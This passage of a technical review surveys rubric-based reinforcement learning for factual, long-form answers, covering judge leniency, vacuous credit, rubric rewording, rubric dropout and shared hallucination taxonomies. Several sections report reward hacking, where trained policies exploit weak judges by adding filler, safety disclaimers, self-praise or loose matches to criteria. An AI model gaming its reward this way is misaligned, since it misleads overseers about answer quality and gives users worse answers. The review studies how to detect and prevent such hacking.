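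The sentence scores also change the GRPO update. If a response has a positive advantage, any sentence that contradicts the evidence gets a negative one of the same size. If the response has a negative advantage, any sentence that the evidence entails gets a positive one. Neutral sentences, which score 0, keep the advantage of the whole response. Li and Ng observed that reasoning contains connecting words such as "Wait", which evidence can't support, and a score of 0 suits these. But an invented detail that the evidence doesn't cover also scores 0, so it becomes more probable whenever the response has a positive advantage.

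*FARCA* (2026) replaces the three values with a continuous scale. A verifier gives each claim a support score h between 0 and 1, and the claim's factual score is

r = 2h − 1

A claim therefore scores 0 only if h is exactly 0.5, so how unmentioned claims are scored depends on the verifier. A verifier that gives them an h of 0.5 would follow Li and Ng's rule, but one that gives them an h near 0 would penalise them almost as much as contradictions.

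### Experiments that change one part of the reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of three reward terms, keeping the rest of the method the same. The precision term is S/(T + 1), the detail term rises with the logarithm of the number of supported claims, and the judge term adds a bonus when a judge prefers the response to the untrained model's. They then used a different judge, GPT-4o, to measure each trained model's win rate against the untrained model.

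| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The second combination has the highest precision, the most supported claims and the lowest win rate. On inspection, its responses contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. This is better evidence that rewarding supported claims produces filler than the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, because only the reward differs between the rows. Amatya and colleagues also trained FactGRPO with and without the judge term and found no measurable difference, but they used a tenth of the training.

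*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the balance between including known facts and avoiding errors. Before training, the researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-14B, checked the claims against Wikipedia and made a checklist of the supported ones. A recall term rewards the share of the checklist that a new response covers, and a precision term penalises contradictions of it. A truthfulness term averages the scores that a small model gives to all claims in the response. This model was trained on supported and refuted claims.

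Training with only the two checklist terms barely changed precision on the LongWiki benchmark, which went from 43.5% to 42.4%, or recall, which went from 0.66 to 0.68. Training with only the truthfulness term raised precision to 72.4% but lowered recall to 0.37. The win rate on LongFact, another benchmark, was 95.0% with the checklist terms and 36.8% with the truthfulness term. Giving half the weight to truthfulness and a quarter to each checklist term produced a precision of 55.2%, a recall of 0.68 and a win rate of 94.6%.

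Li and colleagues describe a steady trade-off in which more weight on truthfulness raises precision and lowers recall. Their LongWiki results look more like a threshold. Recall stayed between 0.68 and 0.70 in every run whose reward included a recall term, and fell to 0.43 or lower in both runs without one. A small reward for including expected facts may therefore be enough to prevent very short or evasive answers.

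Adding a reward for the number of claims had a similar effect. Li and colleagues started from a version of the model fine-tuned on reasoning examples. Training it with FActScore precision alone gave a LongFact recall of 0.41 and a win rate of 30%. Adding the number of claims to the reward raised recall to 0.65 and the win rate to 70%, while precision fell only from 78.0% to 75.7%. The extra claims apparently made these answers more useful, whereas the detail term made FactGRPO's answers less useful. The two experiments used different starting models, data and reward formulas, so we can't tell from them when a bonus for detail becomes harmful.

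These experiments change which qualities the reward includes and how much each counts, but not the rule for deciding whether a claim is factual. Chen, Asai and colleagues came closest to changing that rule alone. They kept the continuous, claim-by-claim reward but counted claims the evidence doesn't contradict instead of claims it supports. The policy then produced true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval performance fell.

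Counting contradictions therefore does not by itself explain why Binary RAR kept its win rate. In another variant, the same judge read the whole response but rated its factuality from 0 to 10, and the policy learned to exploit the judge's preference for certain styles. The two variants suggest that Binary RAR benefits from combining a verdict on the whole response with a strict yes-or-no score. It also depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the team's tests, a weak penalty led the policy to give brief, uninformative answers that contradicted nothing, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

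Work on rubric-induced preference drift also comes close to isolating the effect of wording. Rewording a rubric changed the trained policy's behaviour even when the rubric's agreement with a benchmark did not fall.

The effect of training for faithfulness to a supplied source is harder to judge. Amatya and colleagues; Chen, Asai and colleagues; and Li, Wang and colleagues mostly tested models that answered from memory, so their results don't show what a model does when its source is wrong. In that case, source-based and world-based rewards would favour opposite responses, as in the Golden Gate Bridge example. Training one model on each reward and testing both with a mix of accurate and altered sources would measure this difference directly. With only accurate sources, the two models could look equally factual.

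## Loosely worded criteria and how they are tightened

Even within a single rubric, a judge can apply a criterion more loosely than its writer intended. Training reinforces whatever the judge credits, so the policy then learns to satisfy the looser version.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric writer wants the response to ask where the patient lives. But if the criterion reads "considers the patient's location", a judge can also accept a remark that guidelines differ between regions. Suppose the rubric contains this criterion and "gives a checkup interval", weighted equally, and the policy produces four responses. Each cell gives the reward, followed by the advantage.

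| Response | Author's reading | Judge's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Asks where the patient lives, gives an interval | 1.0 (+1.41) | 1.0 (+1.00) |
| Asks where the patient lives, gives no interval | 0.5 (0.00) | 0.5 (−1.00) |
| Says that guidelines differ, gives an interval | 0.5 (0.00) | 1.0 (+1.00) |
| Says that guidelines differ, gives no interval | 0.0 (−1.41) | 0.5 (−1.00) |

The judge counts all four responses as meeting the location criterion, so the criterion cancels out and does not train the policy to ask the question. If other responses in the group ignored location, the criterion would affect training again, but it would reinforce the remark about guidelines as much as the question.

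Fan and Yoon call credit for missing content "vacuous credit". To measure how common it is, they took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited responses, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic statements and left the required content in place, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore changed few of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. If GPT-5.5 missed some of that content, the judges were less lenient than these figures suggest.

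### A weak judge and a strong judge

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published a study of how such errors build up over training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, they trained once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping the other settings the same. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses to 300 test prompts with the same criteria and instructions. Training did not use the panel's verdicts.

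To measure reward hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues look at the criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but didn't credit at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If three newly credited criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

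| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before, because mistakes make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria as genuine improvements run out. Other scores are better evidence that the weak judge harmed training. In medicine, the weak judge's own reward kept rising, but the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had fallen to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached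 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of responses graded by medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, with a macro-F1 (which weights passes and fails equally) of 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel. Some of the "exploitation" under the strong judge may therefore be disagreement between equally good judges. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, scored 76.3, about four points lower. A modest difference on ordinary responses can apparently become large during training, because the policy moves towards responses that the weaker judge gets wrong.

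### Three kinds of undeserved credit

For each of 53,447 undeserved credits, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence why the training judge was wrong. A smaller model then sorted the explanations into three types. One criterion from their rubrics can illustrate all three types. It requires the response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood.

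- **Part of a compound criterion (36.0%):** The response mentions the rise in plasma volume but not the dilution, and the judge credits the whole criterion.
- **Implied content (34.6%):** The response says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy because the blood is more dilute. A reader could infer that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, but the response doesn't say so.
- **A related topic (29.4%):** The response says that pregnancy has large effects on the blood, and the judge accepts this because the subject is right.

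The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

### When the rubric itself falls short

Using a strong judge didn't ensure that training improved the answers. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three panel models compared the trained policy with the base model on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

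| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Only 8.6% was for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

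The weights favour adding content, even at some risk of error. Criteria that require the judge to check correctness, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", have 3.6% of the total weight. The rubrics have about 26 criteria each, so an average criterion has just under 4% of the weight. Including one more expected fact therefore earns about as much as the average rubric offers for correctness overall. A correctness criterion also penalises only the first false statement, since a response can't fail it twice.

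This explanation is based on correlations, because no training run changed the balance between the two types of criteria. Each setting also had only one run. The same trained policy lost less overall quality on HealthBench prompts (0.24 points instead of 1.02), and HealthBench has more criteria about errors and omissions (22.5% of the weight). But the policy never trained on those criteria, so the smaller loss doesn't show that a more balanced rubric would have helped.

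The fall in factual correctness also depends on how errors are counted. The rating is based on the number of false claims, with the lowest rating for five or more, so a longer answer with the same share of false claims gets a worse rating. The number of "include" criteria a response met correlated with its number of false claims (0.20), but not with the share of its claims that were false (−0.01).

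The prompt used for the comparisons "without a rubric" is effectively a second rubric, with more emphasis on accuracy and brevity. It includes five named qualities and an instruction to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The reversal from 85.8% to 78.4% shows that the training rubrics left out qualities that this prompt includes, but doesn't establish that either definition is correct.

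### Ambiguity, weak judges and missing criteria

Only some of the undeserved credit comes from different readings of a criterion. The grading instructions told the judge to fail a criterion unless the response met every part, so passing a response that met only one part is a mistake under any reading. The same applies to about half of the "implied content" cases (16.6% of the total), where the response made the main claim but left out a required reason or qualification. Passing a response for any remark on the right topic (21.1%) is also hard to defend.

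The remaining cases are more open to interpretation because the instructions don't specify whether a statement counts if the reader has to infer it (17.9%) or whether a closely related concept is enough (8.3%). On this rough division, unclear definitions could explain about a quarter of the undeserved credit, and the rest comes from weak judging.

Even this estimate is uncertain, because Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge but never the wording of the criteria. All three panel members rejected these responses, which suggests that the criteria were clear to capable judges, although strong judges can also share a default reading that the criterion's author didn't intend. To describe the errors, GPT-5.4 was asked which requirement the judge had failed to enforce. This wording presupposed that the judge was at fault, so GPT-5.4 had little opportunity to attribute an error to an ambiguous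 criterion.

The preference for the base model has yet another cause. Strong judges applied the rubric and still rewarded answers that were worse by the standards of the second prompt. Clearer wording wouldn't fix this, because the rubric lacked criteria for the qualities that declined.

A controlled experiment shows that consistent undeserved credit can cause this kind of damage. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric-based judge and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature. They tested four features on two datasets, VerInstruct (for instruction following) and HealthBench. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The table shows how the trained policies performed on related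 tests.

| Feature that earned a bonus | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct | HealthBench, after training on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Praise of its own answer | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| A particular format | 27.3 | No hacking |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | 43.2 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. The bonus for self-praise therefore left the policy worse than it was before training. This decline did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general test judged by a model, where the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5 and the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5.

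Hacking began between step 68 and step 478. In both datasets, it began earlier for features that were more common in successful responses at the start of training. The policy could therefore pick up the loose reading of a criterion early, because responses that satisfy the loose reading often satisfy the strict one too. For example, a response that asks where the patient lives may well mention that guidelines vary. However, Wang and colleagues added the bonus on top of the rubric and did not change the wording of the criteria, so the size of the effect for an ambiguous criterion is unknown.

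### Splitting criteria and writing to intent

Compound criteria that an answer only partly meets can be split into smaller ones. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) recommends splitting no further than the smallest *meaningful* unit, because smaller pieces can reward answers that are confidently wrong.

This can happen with the criterion "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours" from the bicarbonate rubric. Suppose an author splits it into "recommends sodium bicarbonate", "states a dose", "covers the first four hours" and "gives the dose as about 150 mEq". A response that prescribes 780 mEq over four hours would meet three of the four criteria, while a response that recommends bicarbonate but leaves the dose to a doctor would meet only one. The dangerous answer would then score higher than the cautious one, although neither would get any credit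 under the original criterion. By contrast, splitting the criterion about blood in pregnancy would do little harm, because each of its two facts is useful alone.

Mehta and colleagues also ask rubric writers to restate what the user wants before they write criteria. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric that took the request literally would reward lists of beginner vocabulary.

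Each author then tests the criterion on the judge. The author grades a response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same grade, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. This is much like Fan and Yoon's deletion test but happens before training. In one case, the criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the test showed that the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The author fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words.

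Training Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts with such rubrics raised the share of criteria it met on unseen prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%. Scores also rose on two independent tests of instruction following, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. These gains show that the rubrics work as rewards, but not how much the careful wording contributed, because Mehta and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on loosely worded rubrics. They also did only one run and didn't measure the harm from splitting criteria too finely.

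### Revising criteria during training

An author can't foresee every response that a policy will find. *MetaRubric* therefore revises criteria as training goes on. At the end of each stage, a model reads recent responses and proposes a clearer version of one ambiguous criterion, for example "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". The system accepts the change only if it passes two checks:

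1. The new wording brings the judge's verdicts closer to those of a reference panel on held-out responses.
2. A separate review confirms that the requirement in the initial rubric hasn't changed.

Without the second check, revisions could shift the wording towards whatever the policy already does. In the HealthBench run with Qwen3-4B, the system revised 45.2% of the 10,448 criteria at least once, and the average criterion grew from 40.8 to 46.3 words.

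*MetaRubric* also gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails. Its judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. The table gives accuracy scores on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, for versions of Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Score |
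|---|---|
| None | 8.83 |
| GRPO with a fixed rubric | 10.56 |
| MetaRubric | 13.02 |
| MetaRubric without revised wording or weights | 9.85 |
| New run with MetaRubric's final rubric | 9.04 |
| Dr. GRPO | 13.28 |

Revising the wording and weights added about three points. Without these revisions, MetaRubric did worse than ordinary GRPO, so the three-part scoring alone did not produce the gain.

The final rubric, with all its clarifications, helped little in a new run. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they match the errors the policy is making at the time. This result is discouraging for developers who hope to write one precise rubric and reuse it, although it comes from a single run per setting. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, did slightly better than MetaRubric on this test and worse on the other three, so changing the wording is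 not the only way to get a gain of this size.

### Checking values with a program

Some criteria don't need a judge's interpretation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check criteria about a definite value, such as a number, a time or a position in an image. A model first extracts the value from the response, and the program compares it with the correct one. This addresses the problem of implied content, since the model should find nothing to extract from a response that never commits to an answer.

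The extracting model receives neither the correct value nor the image that the question is about. It might copy the value, or use the image to work out the answer itself and then credit the response for it. Hiding the image from the judge was a weakness in *V-Rubrics*, but hiding it from the extracting model is a safeguard here.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ordinary responses and on sets of 250 responses that they built to mislead it. The middle columns give the rate of undeserved credit.

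| Method | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, with the answer and image hidden | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% | 95.0% |
| Program, with only the answer hidden | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% | 94.9% |
| Program, with nothing hidden | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% | 94.6% |
| No program | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% | 95.3% |

The program reduced undeserved credit modestly when the answer and image were hidden, less when only the answer was hidden, and not at all when nothing was hidden. Accuracy on ordinary responses was almost the same for all four methods, so a developer who tested only on those would have had no reason to prefer hiding both. The difference in undeserved credit matters because training can make unusual responses common.

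On 15 visual question answering benchmarks, policies trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than policies rewarded only for the final answer. This comparison shows the benefit of adding a rubric but doesn't isolate the program's contribution.

The method also has a narrow scope. Yu and colleagues don't allow a model to turn a complex judgement into "true" or "false" and pass that to the program, since the model would still be making the judgement. The criteria "explains why the first correction is only partial" and "contains no unsupported claims" therefore remain with the judge.

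### Graded scales based on expert judgements

When a response partly meets a criterion, a yes-or-no verdict is either too generous or too harsh. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses grades of 0, 1 and 2 and describes what each grade means. Its policy rewrites questions into search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the explanations became four criteria, such as whether the query keeps the important names and dates. Before training, the team checked the judge's scores against held-out expert grades.

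They compared training Qwen3-1.7B on a reward for search results alone with training it on that reward plus the rubric. The table shows how often the answer appeared in the top three results across 9,000 test questions.

| Method | Answer in the top three |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Reward for search results only | 71.9% |
| Rubric added, at three different weights | 73.6–74.0% |

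The gain of about two points is small, but it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion because it is measured by whether the search found the answer. As with ComplexConstraints, the experiment tests the whole rubric without isolating the step meant to make it reliable. No run used yes-or-no criteria or a rubric that skipped the check against experts.

A middle grade also needs its own boundary. DeepRubric's definitions of full and partial support overlap, which shows how easily that boundary can become another source of disagreement. The 100 graded examples can anchor the scale only for the kinds of response they include, and a policy may later produce other kinds.

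### Leaving out criteria at random

Another remedy, from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is to remove a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, without changing the wording or the judge. The same criteria are removed for all responses to a prompt. Many rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy with a fixed template of headings and bullet points. With dropout, the template earns credit only when those criteria are kept.

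Yang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the trained models on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Each cell gives the average score late in training, first without dropout and then with about half of the criteria dropped.

| Policy | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 → 30.1 | 50.4 → 57.4 |
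| 4 billion parameters | 23.2 → 26.2 | 41.6 → 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 16.3 → 16.3 | 34.4 → 37.8 |

The largest policy improved mostly on criteria that require substance. On ResearchQA, it met 55.9% of the criteria about comparisons, up from 41.9%, while on HealthBench-Hard it met 35.9% of the criteria about communication, almost unchanged from 35.4%.

Dropout reduces the late decline but doesn't stop it. The largest policy's ResearchQA score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Too much dropout is also harmful, since at 60% the late HealthBench-Hard score was half a point lower than without dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most lowered the score from 28.2 to 27.0.

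Duplicate criteria weaken the effect of randomly dropping criteria. If a rubric lists both "faithful to the source" and "no hallucination" and the judge treats them alike, dropping each independently with probability one half removes both only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together led to higher scores than dropping them independently.

Dropout can't correct a judge's loose reading of a criterion. If the judge accepts a remark about regional guidelines as asking for the patient's location, it will still do so whenever dropout keeps that criterion. Dropout also doesn't single out ambiguous criteria, because it reduces every criterion's average influence equally before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

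### Stopping before the decline

The best scores during training were similar with and without dropout, at 31.5 and 31.2 for the largest policy on HealthBench-Hard. A developer could therefore get much of dropout's benefit by stopping training at the peak, but the peak is hard to find because the training judge's reward keeps rising after it.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that estimates when hacking began, using only the prompts, responses, scores and rubrics in the training logs. On their six runs with a hacked bonus, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Each of these runs had a single, deliberately added bias, which is probably easier to spot than the mix of biases in an ordinary judge.

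Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and calculate

Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Δ is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four main runs, Δ and the panel's reward peaked within 100 steps of each other, with a correlation of at least 0.91.

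In the same experiment, the base model received a reward of 0.75 from the panel when the medical rubric was in its prompt, whereas the policy trained with the weak judge never exceeded 0.38 without the rubric. The model could therefore meet most of the criteria before training if it was shown them.

Δ measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't measure what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ kept improving until close to the end of training, yet the panel preferred the base model's answers when judging without the rubric.

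## Shared taxonomies and the transfer of reward signals

Reusing a reward that someone else has already tested would save a developer much of the work of wording a criterion, testing it and checking the judge. Several research groups have proposed shared taxonomies, which are common sets of names and definitions for errors or qualities. Most of these groups want to make published evaluations comparable, but a shared taxonomy could also help rewards transfer between projects.

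### What could transfer

"Transferable" can mean at least three things:

- **A judge prompt works on another task.** For example, a prompt that finds unsupported claims in news summaries also finds them in summaries of meetings.
- **A reward model works with another rubric.** A model that learned to grade answers against one set of criteria also grades correctly when a developer supplies a different set.
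- **A trained behaviour holds under another group's test.** A policy that one team trained to avoid unsupported claims also does well on another team's benchmark.

The argument for standardising definitions has three premises:

1. Labellers, whether people or judge models, agree more often if they share a definition.
2. If labellers agree, the rewards based on their labels are interchangeable.
3. If two rewards are interchangeable, a policy trained on one will also behave well by the standard of the other.

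### Two proposals for common definitions

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, ask anyone who measures hallucination to specify a reference world, a view and a conflict policy. The reference world determines what is true, the view is the part of that world the model can see, and the conflict policy decides which source wins when sources disagree. A function T then labels each claim as true, false or unknown, and an output y hallucinates if

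claims(y) contains a claim c such that T(c) = false

In Liu and colleagues' opening example, a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London." A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model responds that he is a fictional character with no real address. This response is a hallucination if the passage is the reference world, but correct if the real world is the reference and overrides the passage. Liu and colleagues say that a benchmark should state which world it assumes, but they don't say which verdict is right.

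The unified framework leaves some questions open. In another example, a model invents a population of two million for the fictional country of Freedonia. T labels this claim unknown, so it doesn't count as a hallucination, whereas Ji and colleagues would call it an extrinsic hallucination. A benchmark designer could make it count by adding a rule that whatever the source omits is false, but the framework has no criterion for when to add this rule. It also leaves claim extraction to the designer and excludes hedges such as "X is likely true", unless they give a testable probability such as 70%.

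Liu and colleagues also want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. They exclude cases where training has taught a model to sound confident when it is unsure. The formula can't make this distinction because it refers only to the claims in the output.

QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation) is based on existing practice instead. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, started with the 71 criteria identified by Howcroft and colleagues and added more, partly through two surveys of 60 recent papers each. QCET now has 111 criteria, grouped first by whether an output is compared with nothing, the input, a target output or something external.

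At least four of the 111 cover something a rubric might call "no hallucination". Suppose a system summarises a text that mentions Melbourne but gives no details about it, and the summary adds two claims.

| QCET criterion | What counts as an error | "The capital of Victoria" (true) | "Founded in 1935" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of Additions | Content that isn't in the input | Error | Error |
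| Consistency with Input | An inconsistency with the input | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Factual Truth | A real-world untruth | Acceptable | Error |
| Relative Factual Accuracy | An untruth according to a chosen source | Depends on the source | Depends on the source |

These names would make many disagreements visible, but they don't determine how to judge a response. QCET defines each criterion by what a better system does, such as producing "fewer real-world untruths", and leaves the unit, scale and experimental design to the evaluator. Belz and colleagues expect two well-designed evaluations of the same criterion to agree, in most cases, on which of two systems is better. A training reward needs more than agreement about systems, because it ranks individual responses to the same prompt.

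Assigning a criterion to the right QCET entry can also be difficult. One paper evaluated what it called "naturalness" by asking whether a native speaker could have produced a sentence. Belz and colleagues classify this as "native speaker likeness" because they give the question put to the evaluators priority over the criterion's name. They warn that a keyword search would have led to the wrong entry. Yang and colleagues used a language model to sort the criteria from the papers they surveyed into QCET entries, and had to add six entries. Two annotators gave a sample of 155 assignments average ratings of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5, so most assignments seem acceptable.

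### Whether shared definitions raise agreement

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, tried to unify existing labels. Their benchmark, AggreFact, combines nine datasets in which people had marked errors in news summaries. Four of the datasets had detailed error types, which the team mapped onto one scheme. The scheme records whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic and whether it affects a noun phrase, a predicate (roughly, the verb and what it expresses) or a whole sentence. For example, a "circumstance error" in the dataset FRANK became an intrinsic noun-phrase error.

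Tang and colleagues inspected 30 examples from each of three datasets and found that over 90% of the mappings were accurate. But using the same names for error types didn't make the datasets' labels agree. FRANK and another dataset, XSumFaith, cover the same set of model-written summaries, yet their proportions of error types still differed greatly after the mapping. Tang and colleagues also found 100 summaries that one dataset labelled consistent with the source and another labelled inconsistent, and 98 of these were disagreements between FRANK and XSumFaith. They settled all 100 by their own judgement.

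This is weak evidence against the first premise, because the annotators followed different guidelines, and renaming their labels afterwards couldn't change what they had looked for. The agreement within each dataset is also inconclusive.

| Dataset | Annotators | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang'20 | Crowd workers | Consistent or inconsistent | 0.34 and 0.51 |
| CLIFF | Two experts | Intrinsic, extrinsic, world knowledge, correct | 0.35 and 0.45 |
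| FRANK | Crowd workers | Seven named error types, other, none | 0.53 |
| XSumFaith | Trained annotators | Intrinsic, extrinsic | 0.80 |
| Cao'22 | Researchers and students | Four labels for names and other entities | 0.81 |

Wang'20 and CLIFF each have two values because they cover two collections of news summaries. Agreement was lowest in a dataset with only two labels, and the two experts who labelled CLIFF agreed less than FRANK's crowd workers did. The datasets also differ in whether people labelled words, entities or sentences, so the table can't show how the definition alone affects agreement.

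To test directly whether a shared definition helps, researchers could give one guideline to several independent teams and have other teams write their own. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on judge models by Valjakka and colleagues, in which a more explicit prompt that matched the intended criterion removed most of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. A shared definition therefore seems to help if it is specific and labellers have it before they start.

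More detailed taxonomies can reduce agreement. In *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) reused AggreFact's labels but reduced the scheme to five error types. They expected finer categories to add noise because annotation standards vary widely between datasets, and they acknowledge that both schemes contain some noise. FaithBench gives cleaner evidence because the same annotators rated the same summaries, and these annotators agreed less when the analysis included the middle grades.

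Converting labels can also lose information. FRANK's annotators had marked circumstance errors separately from coreference errors, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. AggreFact merged both into intrinsic noun-phrase errors. Xu and colleagues wanted both categories for their own scheme, but their table lists them as unavailable for FRANK after conversion.

### Whether agreement makes rewards interchangeable

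Two rewards are interchangeable in training if they give nearly the same advantages to the same responses. Overall agreement can be a poor measure of this. Suppose two judges grade 100 groups of eight responses. In 80 groups, both judges pass everything. In the other 20, each judge passes half of the responses, and the two agree on only half of them. The judges agree on 720 of 800 verdicts, or 90%, but the 80 unanimous groups provide no training signal for GRPO. In the groups that affect training, the judges agree no more often than expected by chance. Kappa is 0.44, which suggests a problem, but it also mixes the two kinds of group. A developer should therefore measure agreement within groups or compare the advantages directly.

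AggreFact shows how poorly a detector can transfer even when the task stays nearly the same. Tang and colleagues tested how well detectors could judge whether a summary was consistent with its source, using summaries from two news collections, CNN/DM and XSum. XSum summaries reuse less of the article's wording and tend to contain more errors. All the summaries came from the most recent models in the data at the time. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing scores 50%.

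| Detector | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 70.2% | 59.5% |
| QAFactEval | 67.8% | 63.9% |
| DAE | 65.4% | 70.2% |
| SummaC-Conv | 61.0% | 65.0% |
| ChatGPT, simple prompt | 56.3% | 62.7% |

QuestEval was the best of nine detectors on CNN/DM but fifth on XSum, where DAE was best. DAE was trained on XSumFaith's annotations, which probably explains part of its advantage there. The margins of error are about two to four points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

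Errors with the same label were also not equally easy to detect across datasets, and detectors differed in which dataset was easier. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT flagged 56% of CNN/DM summaries with an intrinsic noun-phrase error and 83% of XSum summaries with one. QuestEval flagged 63% in CNN/DM and 33% in XSum. These figures don't account for false alarms, so ChatGPT may simply have flagged more XSum summaries of every kind.

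The best cut-off for calling a summary consistent was also higher on CNN/DM than on XSum for every detector that produced a score. This difference would matter less in GRPO if the reward used the raw score, because adding a constant to every score in a group has no effect. A reward that converted the score to pass or fail would need a new cut-off for each dataset.

### One judge prompt on ten datasets

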